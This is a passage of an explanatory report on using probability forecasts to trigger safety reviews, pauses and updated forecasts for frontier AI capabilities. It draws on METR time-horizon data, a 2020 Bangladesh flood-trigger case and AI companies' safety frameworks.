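A 10% level isn't unusually low. Richardson lists studies that put C/L at 0.125 for gritting roads, between 0.01 and 0.12 for deciding how much fuel to load on aircraft, and 0.03 for drying raisins. People with different costs should act on the same forecast at different probabilities, so a company shouldn't just copy a rival's trigger level. The rule also assumes calibrated probabilities, so the company should first correct for any bias that its forecasters' record shows.

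### When the loss is catastrophic

Forecasters can disagree widely about L even when they agree on the rule, the price of a review and the size of the disaster. Someone who thinks the chance of a $400 billion disaster after a crossing is 1%, not 0.1%, would put L at $4 billion, which gives a trigger level of 1%. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.01% would put L at $40 million, which gives a trigger level of 100%, so a review would never be worth its cost.

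Regulators in some industries have the data to settle such disputes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of aviation, where regulators use long experience of how aircraft fail to set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. AI developers have no comparable history, and their models may fail in ways nobody has seen.

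The trigger level also depends on whose losses are counted. Abaluck points out that AI companies don't bear all the losses they risk imposing on society. If a company expected to pay only a tenth of the $400 million, its own calculation would also give a trigger level of 100%. This is a strong reason for someone outside the company to have a say in the level.

When the worst outcomes are extreme enough, the forecast hardly affects whether the rule triggers a review. If a regulator values each life at $10 million, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of that loss after a crossing makes L $80 billion, so the $20 million review is worth starting once the probability of a crossing reaches 0.05%. Nobody can show that forecasters are calibrated at probabilities that low, and a leading developer's probability of a crossing would probably be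 above 0.05% nearly all the time.

Reviewing all the time may be sensible if reviews take few resources, but a company has a limited number of people who can do them well. If it can manage four full reviews a year, it should choose a threshold that places them in the four riskiest periods, even if the formula gives a different one.

A pause in development is a harder case because its harms are also large and disputed. It might delay new medicines as well as the company's revenue. Abaluck finds it difficult to set a trigger level for a shutdown, since even a modest risk of extinction could justify one. His only firm example is that a risk above 10% within the next year would require immediate action, and he leaves lower levels to later work. If a company used the same trigger level for reviews and pauses, it would either review far too late or pause far too readily.

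The cost-loss rule also assumes that people care only about their average costs over many decisions. This assumption is reasonable for a council that grits roads every winter, but a society that might not recover from one disaster has reason to act at a lower probability than the formula gives.

### False alarms and missed alarms

A false alarm is a review followed by no crossing, and a missed alarm is a crossing without a review. Lowering the trigger level produces more false alarms and fewer missed ones. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 separate 90-day periods, spread across many companies and thresholds, well-calibrated forecasters give a 2% chance of a crossing in 600 periods, 8% in 250, 20% in 100 and 60% in 50. There are 82 crossings in this example, and the table uses the same invented costs as before.

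| Trigger level | Reviews | False alarms | Missed crossings | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always review | 1,000 | 918 | 0 | $36.4 billion |
| 5% | 400 | 330 | 12 | $26.8 billion |
| 10% | 150 | 100 | 32 | $25.8 billion |
| 50% | 50 | 20 | 52 | $27.8 billion |
| Never review | 0 | 0 | 82 | $32.8 billion |

The 10% level has the lowest total cost, as the formula predicts, but it misses 32 of the 82 crossings. A company could cut missed crossings by more than half by moving to 5%, which would raise total cost by only 4%.

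A wrong trigger level costs much more if the company has misjudged the loss, L. If L is really $4 billion, keeping the 10% level would cost $231 billion, compared with $184 billion for reviewing every time. If L is really $400 million, reviewing every time would cost only $10.6 billion more than the best level. A company that is unsure about L should therefore lean towards a low trigger level, at least for reviews at this price.

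The false alarm rate depends on whether it is measured against reviews or against periods without a crossing. With a 10% trigger, two-thirds of reviews are false alarms, but only 11% of the periods without a crossing trigger a review. The share of reviews that are false alarms is lower than the nine in ten that a 10% forecast might suggest, because some reviews start when the forecast is 20% or 60%.

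Too many false alarms may lead people to ignore the warnings. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith apply the cost-loss rule to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who leave work for an hour at $10 each lose $60, while a wolf might kill three sheep worth $200 each. The boy should therefore raise the alarm when the probability of a wolf reaches 10%. Up to 90% of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers stopped coming when about 67% had been false.

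If false alarms make people less likely to respond, a higher trigger level may work better. In Roulston and Smith's simplest model, the share of warnings that people act on equals the trigger level, so a 30% level means they act on 30% of warnings. The best level is then about 58%, even when acting costs almost nothing. This is close to the 60% that the British weather service used for early warnings of severe weather. The benefit of a higher level varies, and for rare events and people with little patience for false alarms, it reduced average costs by less than 5%.

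A forecast trigger makes the review compulsory, so staff cannot skip it, but after nine reviews that found nothing they may do the tenth carelessly. Making the reviews shorter is probably a better remedy than raising the trigger probability, because it reduces the burden without missing more crossings of the capability threshold.

### How early a review should start

The company also has to allow enough time to finish the review. The trend since 2023 put the 40-hour crossing in December 2026, about 380 days after 24 November 2025. As an invented example, suppose forecasters give the crossing day a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of day 380 and a standard deviation of 120 days.

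The review takes 90 days. The company decides to start when there is a 10% chance that a model will have crossed the threshold by the time the review would end. In a normal distribution, 10% of the probability lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations under the mean, so

start day = 380 − (1.28 × 120) − 90 ≈ 136

Changing only the standard deviation gives very different dates.

| Standard deviation | Start of the review | Time before the expected crossing |
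|---|---|---|
| 60 days | Day 213 (25 June 2026) | 167 days |
| 120 days | Day 136 (9 April 2026) | 244 days |
| 240 days | 18 days before the count begins (6 November 2025) | 398 days |

With a standard deviation of 240 days, the trigger has already fired by 24 November. Less certain forecasts therefore lead to earlier reviews, which seems right, since a company that knows less about when a danger will arrive needs more time to prepare. But managers can also postpone a review by overstating their certainty. Claiming a standard deviation of 60 days instead of 120 delays the review by 11 weeks, even though forecasts of AI dates have sometimes been wrong by years.

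Greater uncertainty makes the review start earlier only when the trigger level is below 50%. At 50%, the review starts on day 290, however uncertain the forecasters are. At 60%, it starts on day 305 if the forecast's standard deviation is 60 days and on day 351 if it is 240 days, so the company with the poorer forecast acts later. The cost-loss rule doesn't account for this drawback of high trigger levels.

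The calculation treats the distribution as fixed. If forecasters update it because no model has crossed the threshold yet, the start moves from day 136 to about day 153. New test results could move it much further.

Ninety days may also be too short, because it covers only the review. If the reviewers conclude that the model needs new safeguards, and engineers take another 120 days to build them, the company needs 210 days. With that lead time, the trigger would fire on day 16, in December 2025. A company that updates its forecast only once a month should add up to 30 days to cover the gap between updates.

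### How late a test can be

Companies that wait for test results face a different kind of delay, which Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model theoretically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They assume that danger lies on a single scale, that testers can order their tests along it, and that no test ever detects an ability that isn't there. Testers estimate how dangerous an AI model is from the highest level that any test detects.

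Each part of the scale has a sensitivity, which measures how readily the tests there pick up an ability. If the sensitivity is a constant k, the threshold is y* and the model's true level is y, the chance that the tests have detected the crossing is

1 − e^(−k(y − y*))

This is zero when the model is exactly at the threshold and rises as the model goes further past it, so a test of this kind can detect a crossing only after it has happened.

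Bova and colleagues illustrate the delay with a danger scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5 and models that become one unit more dangerous with each step of progress. The average delay is half a step with a sensitive set of tests (k = 2) and 1.5 steps with tests a quarter as sensitive. If each step took four months, the delays would be two months and six months.

Bova and colleagues next suppose that sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because evaluators lacked the resources to design harder tests. The weaker set of tests then has a 40% chance of missing the crossing, even when models reach the top of the scale, and the stronger set has about a 10% chance. Raising the threshold to a level where the tests are already thin increases the chance of a miss to more than 80% for both sets. A company that puts all its effort into tests just below its threshold therefore takes a considerable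 risk. They recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current level of AI and tests for more severe dangers.

The numbers are only illustrations. Bova and colleagues couldn't readily work out a sensitivity from published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models. The model excludes false positives, so it can't show how many unnecessary reviews a more sensitive set of tests would cause.

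Forecasting doesn't entirely remove the delay, because forecasters often start from test results. In the model, tests with constant sensitivity eventually underestimate danger by about 1/k, which is half a unit for the stronger tests and two units for the weaker ones. Someone who extended the trend in the weaker tests' results would predict the crossing two steps later than it actually happens. At four months a step, that is eight months, far more than the 90-day window in the 40-hour rule. Better tests would improve a forecast trigger as well as a measured one.

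### Staged triggers

A company doesn't have to choose between a full review and doing nothing. It could order extra tests at a low probability, open a review at a higher one and pause training at a higher one still. Each step should be worth its cost compared with the cheaper step before it. If the cheaper step costs C₁ and averts a share e₁ of the loss, and the dearer one costs C₂ and averts e₂, the company should move up when

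p > (C₂ − C₁) / ((e₂ − e₁)L)

The next table applies this to a loss of $400 million. The costs and shares are invented, and each row includes the steps in the rows above it.

| Action | Total cost | Share of the loss averted | Trigger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tests | $1 million | 10% | 2.5% |
| Full review | $20 million | 50% | 12% |
| Short pause | $100 million | 90% | 50% |

The probability threshold for a review is slightly above the earlier 10% because the tests have already averted some of the loss. All three thresholds would fall by a factor of ten if the loss were $4 billion. A pause costing $1 billion would not be worthwhile at any probability if the loss were only $400 million.

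Waiting another month usually improves the forecast but uses up a month of warning. A company that runs extra tests during that month gets a better forecast than it would by only waiting, and it can have reviewers ready in case the results are bad.

As an even simpler first step, a company could ask its forecasters to consider every model above a certain amount of training compute. The Frontier Model Forum thinks compute thresholds are at best an initial filter for finding models that may need closer scrutiny. The company should also let forecasters add models below that threshold, since better algorithms can make a model dangerous with less compute.

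Pauses need a rule for ending as well as starting. Abaluck would let development resume when the forecast probability of disaster if work restarts has stayed lower for a fixed period. Without such a period, training would stop and restart every few weeks if the forecast moved between 49% and 51%. He also suggests an extensive audit during the pause, which would give the forecasters new evidence.

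### The Bangladesh floods of 2020

Relief agencies have used staged forecast triggers for real disasters. The best-documented case is a United Nations pilot for monsoon floods along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, described in *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020). The UN approved the plan in June 2020. It specified the trigger forecasts, the actions and the funding before any severe flood was expected, and it used readings from one gauging station, at Bahadurabad.

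| Stage | Forecast needed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness, about 10 days ahead | More than a 50% chance that the flow would pass 100,000 cubic metres a second over three days, as happens about one year in five | Money for preparations, such as choosing which households to help |
| Activation, about 5 days ahead | A predicted water level at least 0.85 metres above the government's danger level | Full use of the money for cash payments, care of livestock, and health and hygiene supplies |

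The UN's emergency fund set aside $5.34 million, and the agencies could go straight to activation if the five-day forecast reached its trigger level without an earlier warning. A company should probably allow the same shortcut, so that a sudden jump in capability can start a full review even if nobody has ordered extra tests.

The activation forecast gave a single predicted water level and no probability. The planners allowed for its uncertainty by adding a safety margin to the trigger. According to Hassan (2021), in *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*, they were aiming at a one-in-ten-year flood, which is one metre above the danger level. The forecast was typically wrong by 15 to 30 centimetres, so they lowered the trigger to 0.85 metres. The same approach would lower a 40-hour threshold to about 17 hours if measured time horizons could be too low by a factor of 2.3.

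On 4 July, the ten-day forecast reached its 50% level. The fund approved the money within four hours, its fastest allocation ever. The United Nations' *UN helps monsoon-affected river communities in Bangladesh before peak flooding hits* puts the sum at $5.2 million. The five-day forecast reached its level on 11 July and predicted that the river would pass the mark on 15 July. The river passed it on 14 July, the day the first cash payments went out, so the five-day forecast gave only three days of warning.

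Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early*, measured the effect on households. The World Food Programme sent 23,434 households about $53 each, enough for two weeks' food. It had planned to reach 55,500 but could pay only people with a working account at one mobile-money company. Pople and colleagues compared 6,803 households selected for payment with 2,235 on the same lists that missed out because they had no such account.

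About three months later, 80% of children in the unpaid households had eaten at least three meals the day before, and children in the paid households were 5% more likely to have done so. Adults' diets in the paid households were not clearly better. In a later survey of a smaller sample, about 29% of the unpaid households recalled an adult going a whole day without eating during the flood, and paid households were 62% less likely to report this. The paid households had also moved more of their animals to safety before the flood peaked and lost fewer of them.

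Nobody assigned the payments at random, and the paid group had slightly more schooling, so some of the difference could have other causes. Pople and colleagues describe the effects as modest. Their main comparison is between cash and no cash, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from paying early. But in the 2019 flood, cash from the same fund arrived 100 days after the peak, too late to help people move their cattle. ReliefWeb reports that agencies used the same kind of trigger again in July 2024, four days before a flood, and reached more people than any earlier action of this type ahead of a sudden disaster.

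### What AI companies can't copy

Because floods recur, the planners could test their trigger against past floods. The Centre for Humanitarian Data checked the two forecasting models separately and together, and the agencies revised their trigger levels as a result. In Hassan's comparison, which goes back to 1987, the readiness trigger would have correctly warned of two severe floods, in 1988 and 2019. It would also have missed three floods and given three false alarms.

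That is a mediocre record, and the comparison may make the trigger look better than it is, because it seems to have used the model's reconstruction of past river flows instead of forecasts issued ten days ahead. The planners could accept it because readiness was cheap and a missed warning didn't prevent activation. Even a false alarm at the activation stage would have done some good, since poor families would still have had the cash. AI companies could try to make false alarms less wasteful by including work in their reviews that would be useful anyway, such as tightening security around model weights.

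An AI company can't check its trigger against a series of past crossings, because it reaches a particular threshold only once. If the trigger fires too late for a dangerous capability, the company may not get a chance to correct it. Losses are also harder to estimate than they are for floods. Hassan's flood levels drew on surveys of how high people's floors, wells and cowsheds stood above the ground, but nobody can measure society's exposure to a new AI capability so directly.

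The river has changed enough to make its history less reliable. The planners meant the 0.85-metre trigger for exceptional floods, but the water passed it in four of the five years from 2016 to 2020. Hassan suggests climate change and changes in the riverbed as possible reasons. AI training methods change much faster than a riverbed, so their history is probably even less reliable for setting a trigger.

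A company could still backtest its rule on thresholds that its models have already crossed, such as an eight-hour time horizon, to see when the forecast probability would first have reached 10%. It would need forecasters, human or AI, who don't know when the models crossed those thresholds.

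## Rules for updating the forecast

A company can avoid a 10% trigger without breaking its own rule if it can choose when to revise the forecast and which results to count. In the hypothetical rule, forecasters revise the forecast every month and within a week of any new model's test results. The company still has to specify what evidence the forecasters must consider, how they turn it into a new probability, and what the company will publish.

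The evidence should include results the company might prefer to ignore, such as the scores of its unreleased models. No list can cover everything, so forecasters should be free to use other evidence if they explain why it matters. They can also state in advance how much a particular result would change their forecast. Outsiders can then check whether they follow through, since FRI's biorisk surveys suggest they may not.

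Each published revision needs at least a date, the old and new forecasts, and the reason for the change. Abaluck would release less, to protect the laboratories' secrets. His AI forecasters would publish only probabilities and give the regulator sealed explanations. Outsiders who saw a forecast fall from 12% to 8% could not tell whether a test result or a new method had caused the drop.

### The timing of revisions

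Calendar revisions are the easiest to audit, because everyone knows when the next forecast is due. However, a forecast can become outdated between revisions, since time horizons with a doubling time of 89 days grow by about 25% in a month. Forecasters also miss deadlines. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 2 April, announced tentative plans for a new forecast every quarter. The next one appeared 136 days later, on 16 August, because other publications had taken priority, and the project had published no further update by 24 November. A safety rule could discourage delays by treating an overdue forecast as if it had reached the level that triggers a review, although a staff illness might then be enough to trigger one.

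Revising after listed events is faster, but the company has to define the events. A test result could count as "surprising" if it falls outside the range to which forecasters gave an 80% chance. If they are well calibrated, about one result in five will fall outside it. The company also shouldn't wait for an outside body to publish a score, because METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time horizon evaluation and skips some models altogether, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It would be safer to count the time allowed for a revision from the end of a model's training, so that nobody can postpone the revision by postponing the tests.

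A rule that requires updates only after events can miss a slowdown. If forecasters expected two new models in the spring and neither appeared, progress may be slower than they thought, but the rule would not require them to revise their forecast. If so, the forecast would stay too high until the next event.

Forecasters can also overreact to one new model's result. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a post on LessWrong, points out that METR's confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. A single time horizon is therefore weak evidence that the trend has changed, and forecasters should refit the whole series whenever a new model is measured.

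Continuous revision is practical only with AI forecasters, and the evidence that they revise well is mixed. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) paired Metaculus questions with news items and compared each model's revisions with the human crowd's. Across 1,613 pairs, the models often moved in the right direction but much too little. They were small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, so today's leading systems may respond better. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracked newer AI forecasters while they researched each question. One system's average Brier score on 229 ForecastBench questions improved from 0.200 to 0.160 between its first and last recorded forecasts, though not steadily. These revisions took place within a single research session, which is quite different from following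 a question for months.

Frequent revision also makes random error more likely to start a review. Suppose the true probability stays at 7%, and each forecast has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. One forecast has about a 7% chance of reaching 10%. The chance that at least one does so is 19% with three monthly forecasts and over 99% with 90 daily forecasts. In practice an AI forecaster's errors probably persist from day to day, so the problem would be less severe. Averaging a week's forecasts would reduce it further and delay a genuine warning by only a few days.

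People tend to have the opposite problem. *Lumpy Forecasts*, a study of professional economic forecasters, finds that they revise in jumps and attributes this to the effort of revising and to strategic concerns. An unchanged forecast may therefore mean that nobody looked at it again. A company can ask its panel to confirm each month that it has considered the new evidence, even if the forecast stays the same.

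It is probably best to revise the forecast monthly and also after listed events. A daily AI forecast could be used to call the panel together, but not to start a review by itself.

### A worked update

Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to combine an existing forecast with new evidence. The lead-time calculation in the previous section had a mean crossing date of day 380 and a standard deviation of 120 days. Suppose an outside team then tests the same company's models on its own tasks, with its own timings of human experts, and estimates day 258 with a standard deviation of 100 days. If both distributions are normal and their errors are independent, the combined forecast is

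mean = (m₁/s₁² + m₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

standard deviation = 1 / √(1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

Here m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the old forecast, and m₂ and s₂ are those of the new estimate. The formula gives the new estimate 59% of the weight because it is more precise. The combined mean is day 308 and the standard deviation is 77 days. With a 90-day review and a 10% trigger level, the review starts on

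308 − (1.28 × 77) − 90 ≈ day 120

The expected crossing has moved 72 days earlier, but the review starts only 16 days earlier, on day 120 instead of day 136. This is because the forecast has also become more certain, so the company needs a smaller margin for an unusually early crossing. If the standard deviation had stayed at 120 days, the review would have started on day 64.

Some evidence that danger is closer would delay the review. An independent estimate of day 286, more than three months before the original forecast of day 380, would leave the start almost unchanged, and any later estimate would postpone it. If the outside team had agreed with day 380, the review would have been postponed to day 192. This delay is sensible if the second estimate is independent, but the rule gives a company that wants more time a reason to commission studies that confirm what it already believes.

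### Estimates that share data

METR's trend since 2024 also gives a date close to day 258, and its trend since 2023 gives day 380. Forecasters must not use the formula to combine these two dates, because both trends use the same tasks and many of the same models. An error in the human times for those tasks would affect both dates, so treating them as independent would make the forecast look more certain than it is.

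If the errors have a correlation of r, the variance of the best combination is

s₁²s₂²(1 − r²) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂)

With a correlation of 0.5, the mean becomes day 297 and the standard deviation 93 days, so the review should start on day 88. Forecasters who wrongly assumed independence would start it 32 days late.

Usually nobody knows the correlation. Forecasters can then average the two probability distributions with equal weight, which doesn't treat agreement as extra information. That would start the review on about day 71. The drawback of this caution is that the company holds the review earlier, and perhaps unnecessarily.

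Forecasters may also share assumptions without sharing data. In its August update, the AI Futures Project made three estimates of when AI would automate coding, one each from time horizons, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The same people guessed the inputs to all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledged that they might still have favoured numbers that confirmed their views. One of them, Eli Lifland, had seen the output of a simplified speed-up model before setting his inputs for it. The three methods gave similar dates, and Daniel Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because they had agreed "independently". Their agreement is some evidence, but much weaker evidence than agreement between three separate teams would be.

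### When the measurement changes

A forecast can change a lot without any new development in AI. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the software that estimated time horizons. The software should have chosen the curve that best fitted each model's successes and failures, but it also penalised steep curves, so the fitted curves were slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, this increased the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. When METR corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, while earlier models' horizons changed less.

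A 20% cut adds log₂(1 / 0.8), or 0.32, to the number of doublings still needed. This moves the forecast crossing 29 days later with a doubling time of 89 days, and 42 days later with one of 131 days. The true delay would be longer, because lowering only the recent results also makes the trend less steep. If the horizon of a model released a year earlier stayed the same, an 89-day doubling time would become 97 days. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the forecast for a 40-hour crossing would then move more than seven weeks later.

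A delay of this size can cancel a review. In an earlier example, a company with a 15-hour horizon and a 131-day doubling time had about a 15% chance of crossing within 90 days. A correction that cut its horizon to 12 hours would reduce the chance to just under 10%, even though its model's capabilities had not changed.

METR examined other reasonable analytical choices, and some had larger effects than the mistake did. The table converts these effects into delays, assuming a constant doubling time.

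| Change in the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon | Delay at 89 days per doubling | Delay at 131 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the March mistake | Up to 20% lower for recent models | Up to 29 days | Up to 42 days |
| Capping the human time for any task at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models | 14–21 days | 20–31 days |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 36% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 | 57 days | 84 days |
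| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 | 66 days | 97 days |

All of these changes push the crossing later, so a company that could choose its analysis after seeing the results would have several defensible ways to postpone a review. METR warns that the adjustment for errors in human times is very uncertain, and it considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

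A model's measured horizon can fall even when its performance improves. When METR altered Opus 4.6's record to show it passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing those occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length. Forecasters should therefore find out why a horizon has fallen before they lower the probability of a crossing.

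A forecast trigger needs a re-basing clause that sets out how to move from an old measure to a new one. METR's change of task suite in January 2026 is a partial model. METR remeasured 14 models with the new suite, kept the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and joined the two series. It also ran five models on the old tasks with both its old and new testing software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 122 minutes with the old software and 164 with the new, though random variation between runs may explain much of the difference. Without such overlaps, nobody could separate a change in the tests from a change in the models. The overlap has to be large, because in the joined series the doubling time since 2019 stayed the same but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

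The clause should require the company to test its best current model and several older ones with the old and new measures, publish both series, and restate its earlier forecasts on the new scale. This takes extra testing time, and the older models have to remain available. METR could not repeat some of its measurements because developers had withdrawn the models.

The clause must also specify whether a correction changes the threshold. If the company chose 40 hours because it thinks a model that can do a week's work is dangerous, the threshold should stay at 40 hours. But if it chose 40 hours because that was 7.5 times Opus 4.5's horizon, a correction that reduced that horizon from 320 minutes to 256 should lower the threshold to 32 hours. Nobody can infer the reason from the number alone, so the company should record it when it sets the threshold.

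### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project explains its forecast revisions more fully than most forecasters do. Its main forecast is of when AI will reach "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

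| Reason for the April revision | What had changed |
|---|---|
| METR's new task suite | The measurement |
| Results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | The evidence |
| A doubling time of 4 months (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 months (Lifland), down from 5.5 | Partly the measurement and partly the evidence |
| A required time horizon of one year, down from three (Kokotajlo only) | The threshold |

The required horizon is the length of task that an AI system must complete 80% of the time. Reducing it from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at Kokotajlo's new doubling time. That is around a third of his revision, although the calculation is rough because his model doesn't assume a constant doubling time. Lifland's date moved about as far without a change in threshold.

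Kokotajlo lowered the threshold because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and he may well have been right to. But a company that can lower its threshold this way could also raise it after a disappointing model. Reporting the effects of new evidence and threshold changes separately, as in "twelve months from evidence and six from the threshold", would let outsiders see how much each contributed to a revision.

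The August update changed the forecast question. The forecasters had never been clear about whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some had explicitly assumed that nothing would slow it. All their forecasts now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, so dates from before the update are not quite comparable with dates from after it. If a company made this change without restating its old forecasts, the new dates could look like a response to alarming or reassuring news that it never received.

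In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project explains that several newspapers misread an earlier revision by comparing the group's old most likely year with the output of its new model at median settings. The two can differ by years when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. The group accepted some of the blame because it hadn't prominently reported its old medians or its new most likely year. Publishing the same statistic with every update would avoid this confusion.

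On LessWrong, where the April post appeared as *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader asked which future events would change the forecasts. One of the forecasters named clear evidence that METR's trend was accelerating, studies of how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue from AI coding. The August update used estimates of programmers' speed-up and AI companies' revenue. A company could publish such a list before each period, which would make it harder to dismiss an inconvenient result afterwards as irrelevant.

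### Drift and flip-flopping

If a panel expects to raise its forecast next month, it already has a reason to raise it today. A rational forecaster's revisions should therefore average out to zero:

E(pₜ₊₁ | what forecasters know at time t) = pₜ

*Martingale Score* (2025) uses this principle to test language models by checking whether a model's earlier belief predicts the direction of its revision. A company could test its own panel the same way if the question has a fixed deadline, such as whether the threshold will be crossed by 31 December. The invented rule's 90-day window moves forward every month, so the probability of a crossing within it can rise predictably as the threshold gets closer.

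Forecasts can also swing back and forth too much. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) shows that a rational person's beliefs should move, on average, only as much as their uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). A forecast that starts at 10% has an uncertainty of 0.09, so its movement by the time the question resolves should also average 0.09. If the panel goes from 10% to 30%, back to 10%, and then repeats this, its forecast has moved by 0.16 and is no more certain than when it started. One such series could be chance, but a dozen would suggest that the panel overreacts to news.

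According to Griffiths and colleagues (2019) in *Flip-Flop Index*, weather forecasters are also reluctant to change a forecast if they may have to change it back, because instability weakens the message. *Spare change*, a paper on evaluating revised forecasts, likewise warns that unstable forecasts may lose users' trust and force emergency managers to change their plans. But if a panel holds back part of each revision, its published forecast will move only slowly towards the number it believed all along, and its warning will be late. The company should let the panel revise its forecast freely and make the actions that depend on the forecast more stable.

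A one-way ratchet lets revisions bring a review forward but never postpone it, so managers can't avoid a review by arguing for a later forecast. However, it also keeps random errors that make the date too early. If monthly estimates of the crossing date have independent errors with a standard deviation of 30 days, the earliest of twelve will be about 49 days too early on average. A strict ratchet would also have preserved the effect of METR's software mistake, and it might make forecasters hesitate to raise an alarm that they could never withdraw. A milder rule, which requires the company to finish any review it has started even if the forecast changes, has most of the benefit and wastes at most 90 days of reviewers' time.

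Measures that continue indefinitely, such as a hold on new releases, need a lower threshold for ending than for starting. Suppose nine monthly forecasts are 9%, 11%, 9%, 12%, 8%, 6%, 4%, 4% and 4%. If the threshold is 10% for both, the company starts and lifts the hold twice in four months. If it may lift the hold only when the forecast is below 5%, it has one hold that lasts five months. If the forecast must stay below 5% for three months in a row, the hold lasts seven months. These stricter rules for lifting the hold avoid confusion and give some protection against a forecast that is briefly too low, but they keep useful products from customers for much longer.

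Abaluck's restart condition also has a minimum period, though he doesn't say how long it should be or how far the risk must fall. The condition depends on the risk if work resumes, which matters because an ordinary forecast would fall almost as soon as training stopped. Three low forecasts based on the same test results are hardly better than one, so the condition should require new evidence as well as a minimum period, though gathering it may prolong the pause.

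Freezing the threshold stops a company from raising it as its models get close. At 131 days per doubling, raising the threshold from 40 hours to 80 would postpone the expected crossing by more than four months. But a freeze also locks in a threshold that proves too high or depends on a faulty test. The company could allow reductions immediately and delay any increase until the current 90-day window has closed. Even then, a threshold that was too low from the beginning would cause at least one unnecessary review.

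All these rules depend on a dated change log, because nobody can enforce a freeze without knowing when the threshold changed. METR's time horizon page has a log that includes the March correction, and readers can still see the older series. A company's log should separate changes in evidence, measurement, method, question and threshold, and show how far each moved the forecast. Keeping a log takes little work, but its entries could reveal the abilities of unreleased models. The company could give the full log to a regulator immediately and publish it after each forecast's 90-day window closes, though the public would learn of a questionable revision too late to object.

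## Forecasts in AI companies' safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all refer to forecasts of future capabilities in their safety frameworks. Most of these forecasts affect only how often a company tests its models or how large a safety margin it leaves. A few could require new safeguards, but the companies don't specify how probable a capability must be to trigger them.

### Tests scheduled by compute and by calendar

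OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new tests whenever effective compute doubled, and Anthropic's called for them at every fourfold increase. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. But better prompts, tools and fine-tuning (further training for particular uses) can improve a model without a larger training run. Google DeepMind therefore also planned tests after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set a limit of six months. Anthropic used elapsed time because it had no precise way to measure these improvements.

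Anthropic's figures make it possible to compare the compute steps. It estimated that the compute used to train leading models grew 4.2 times a year between 2018 and May 2024, and that better algorithms had the same effect as a further 2.8 times. Together, effective compute grew 11.76 times a year, so an increase by a factor of k takes

days = 365 × ln k / ln 11.76

The last column of the table assumes that developers make two years of progress in each year.

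| Increase in effective compute | Time at the 2018–2024 rate | Time at double that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (OpenAI, 2023) | 103 days | 51 days |
| 4 times (Anthropic) | 205 days | 103 days |
| 6 times (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 265 days | 133 days |

At the older rate, both calendar limits come before the compute steps. If that rate doubled, Anthropic's compute step would bring its next test forward from about day 183 to day 103, while Google DeepMind would still test every three months. Having both kinds of limit makes sense because a compute step adapts to faster progress, and a calendar limit works even when nobody can measure progress. These rates are industry averages, though, and a single company might produce nothing new for months and then train a model with ten times the effective compute of its last one.

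Anthropic initially ran evaluations every three months. An October 2024 review in the published history of its policy reports that one round finished three days late (Anthropic, 2026). The company moved to testing every six months because frequent testing left its teams too little time to improve their methods.

In the same review, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold safety buffer in its policy. It couldn't predict with confidence how far a model was from a threshold using its existing techniques, so it had relied on observation and "rough predictions". Anthropic thought this posed little risk at the time, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. It removed the buffer from the policy and asked staff for informal forecasts instead.

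### Anthropic's informal forecasts

Version 2.2 was in force from May 2025 to February 2026. Once a model passed the fourfold or six-month limit, Anthropic aimed to complete a full assessment within about a month. To keep its existing safeguards, the company had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold without a surprising advance in widely available methods for improving finished models. As part of the assessment, staff forecast how much those methods would improve and how the model would perform on the same tasks in the next round of tests.

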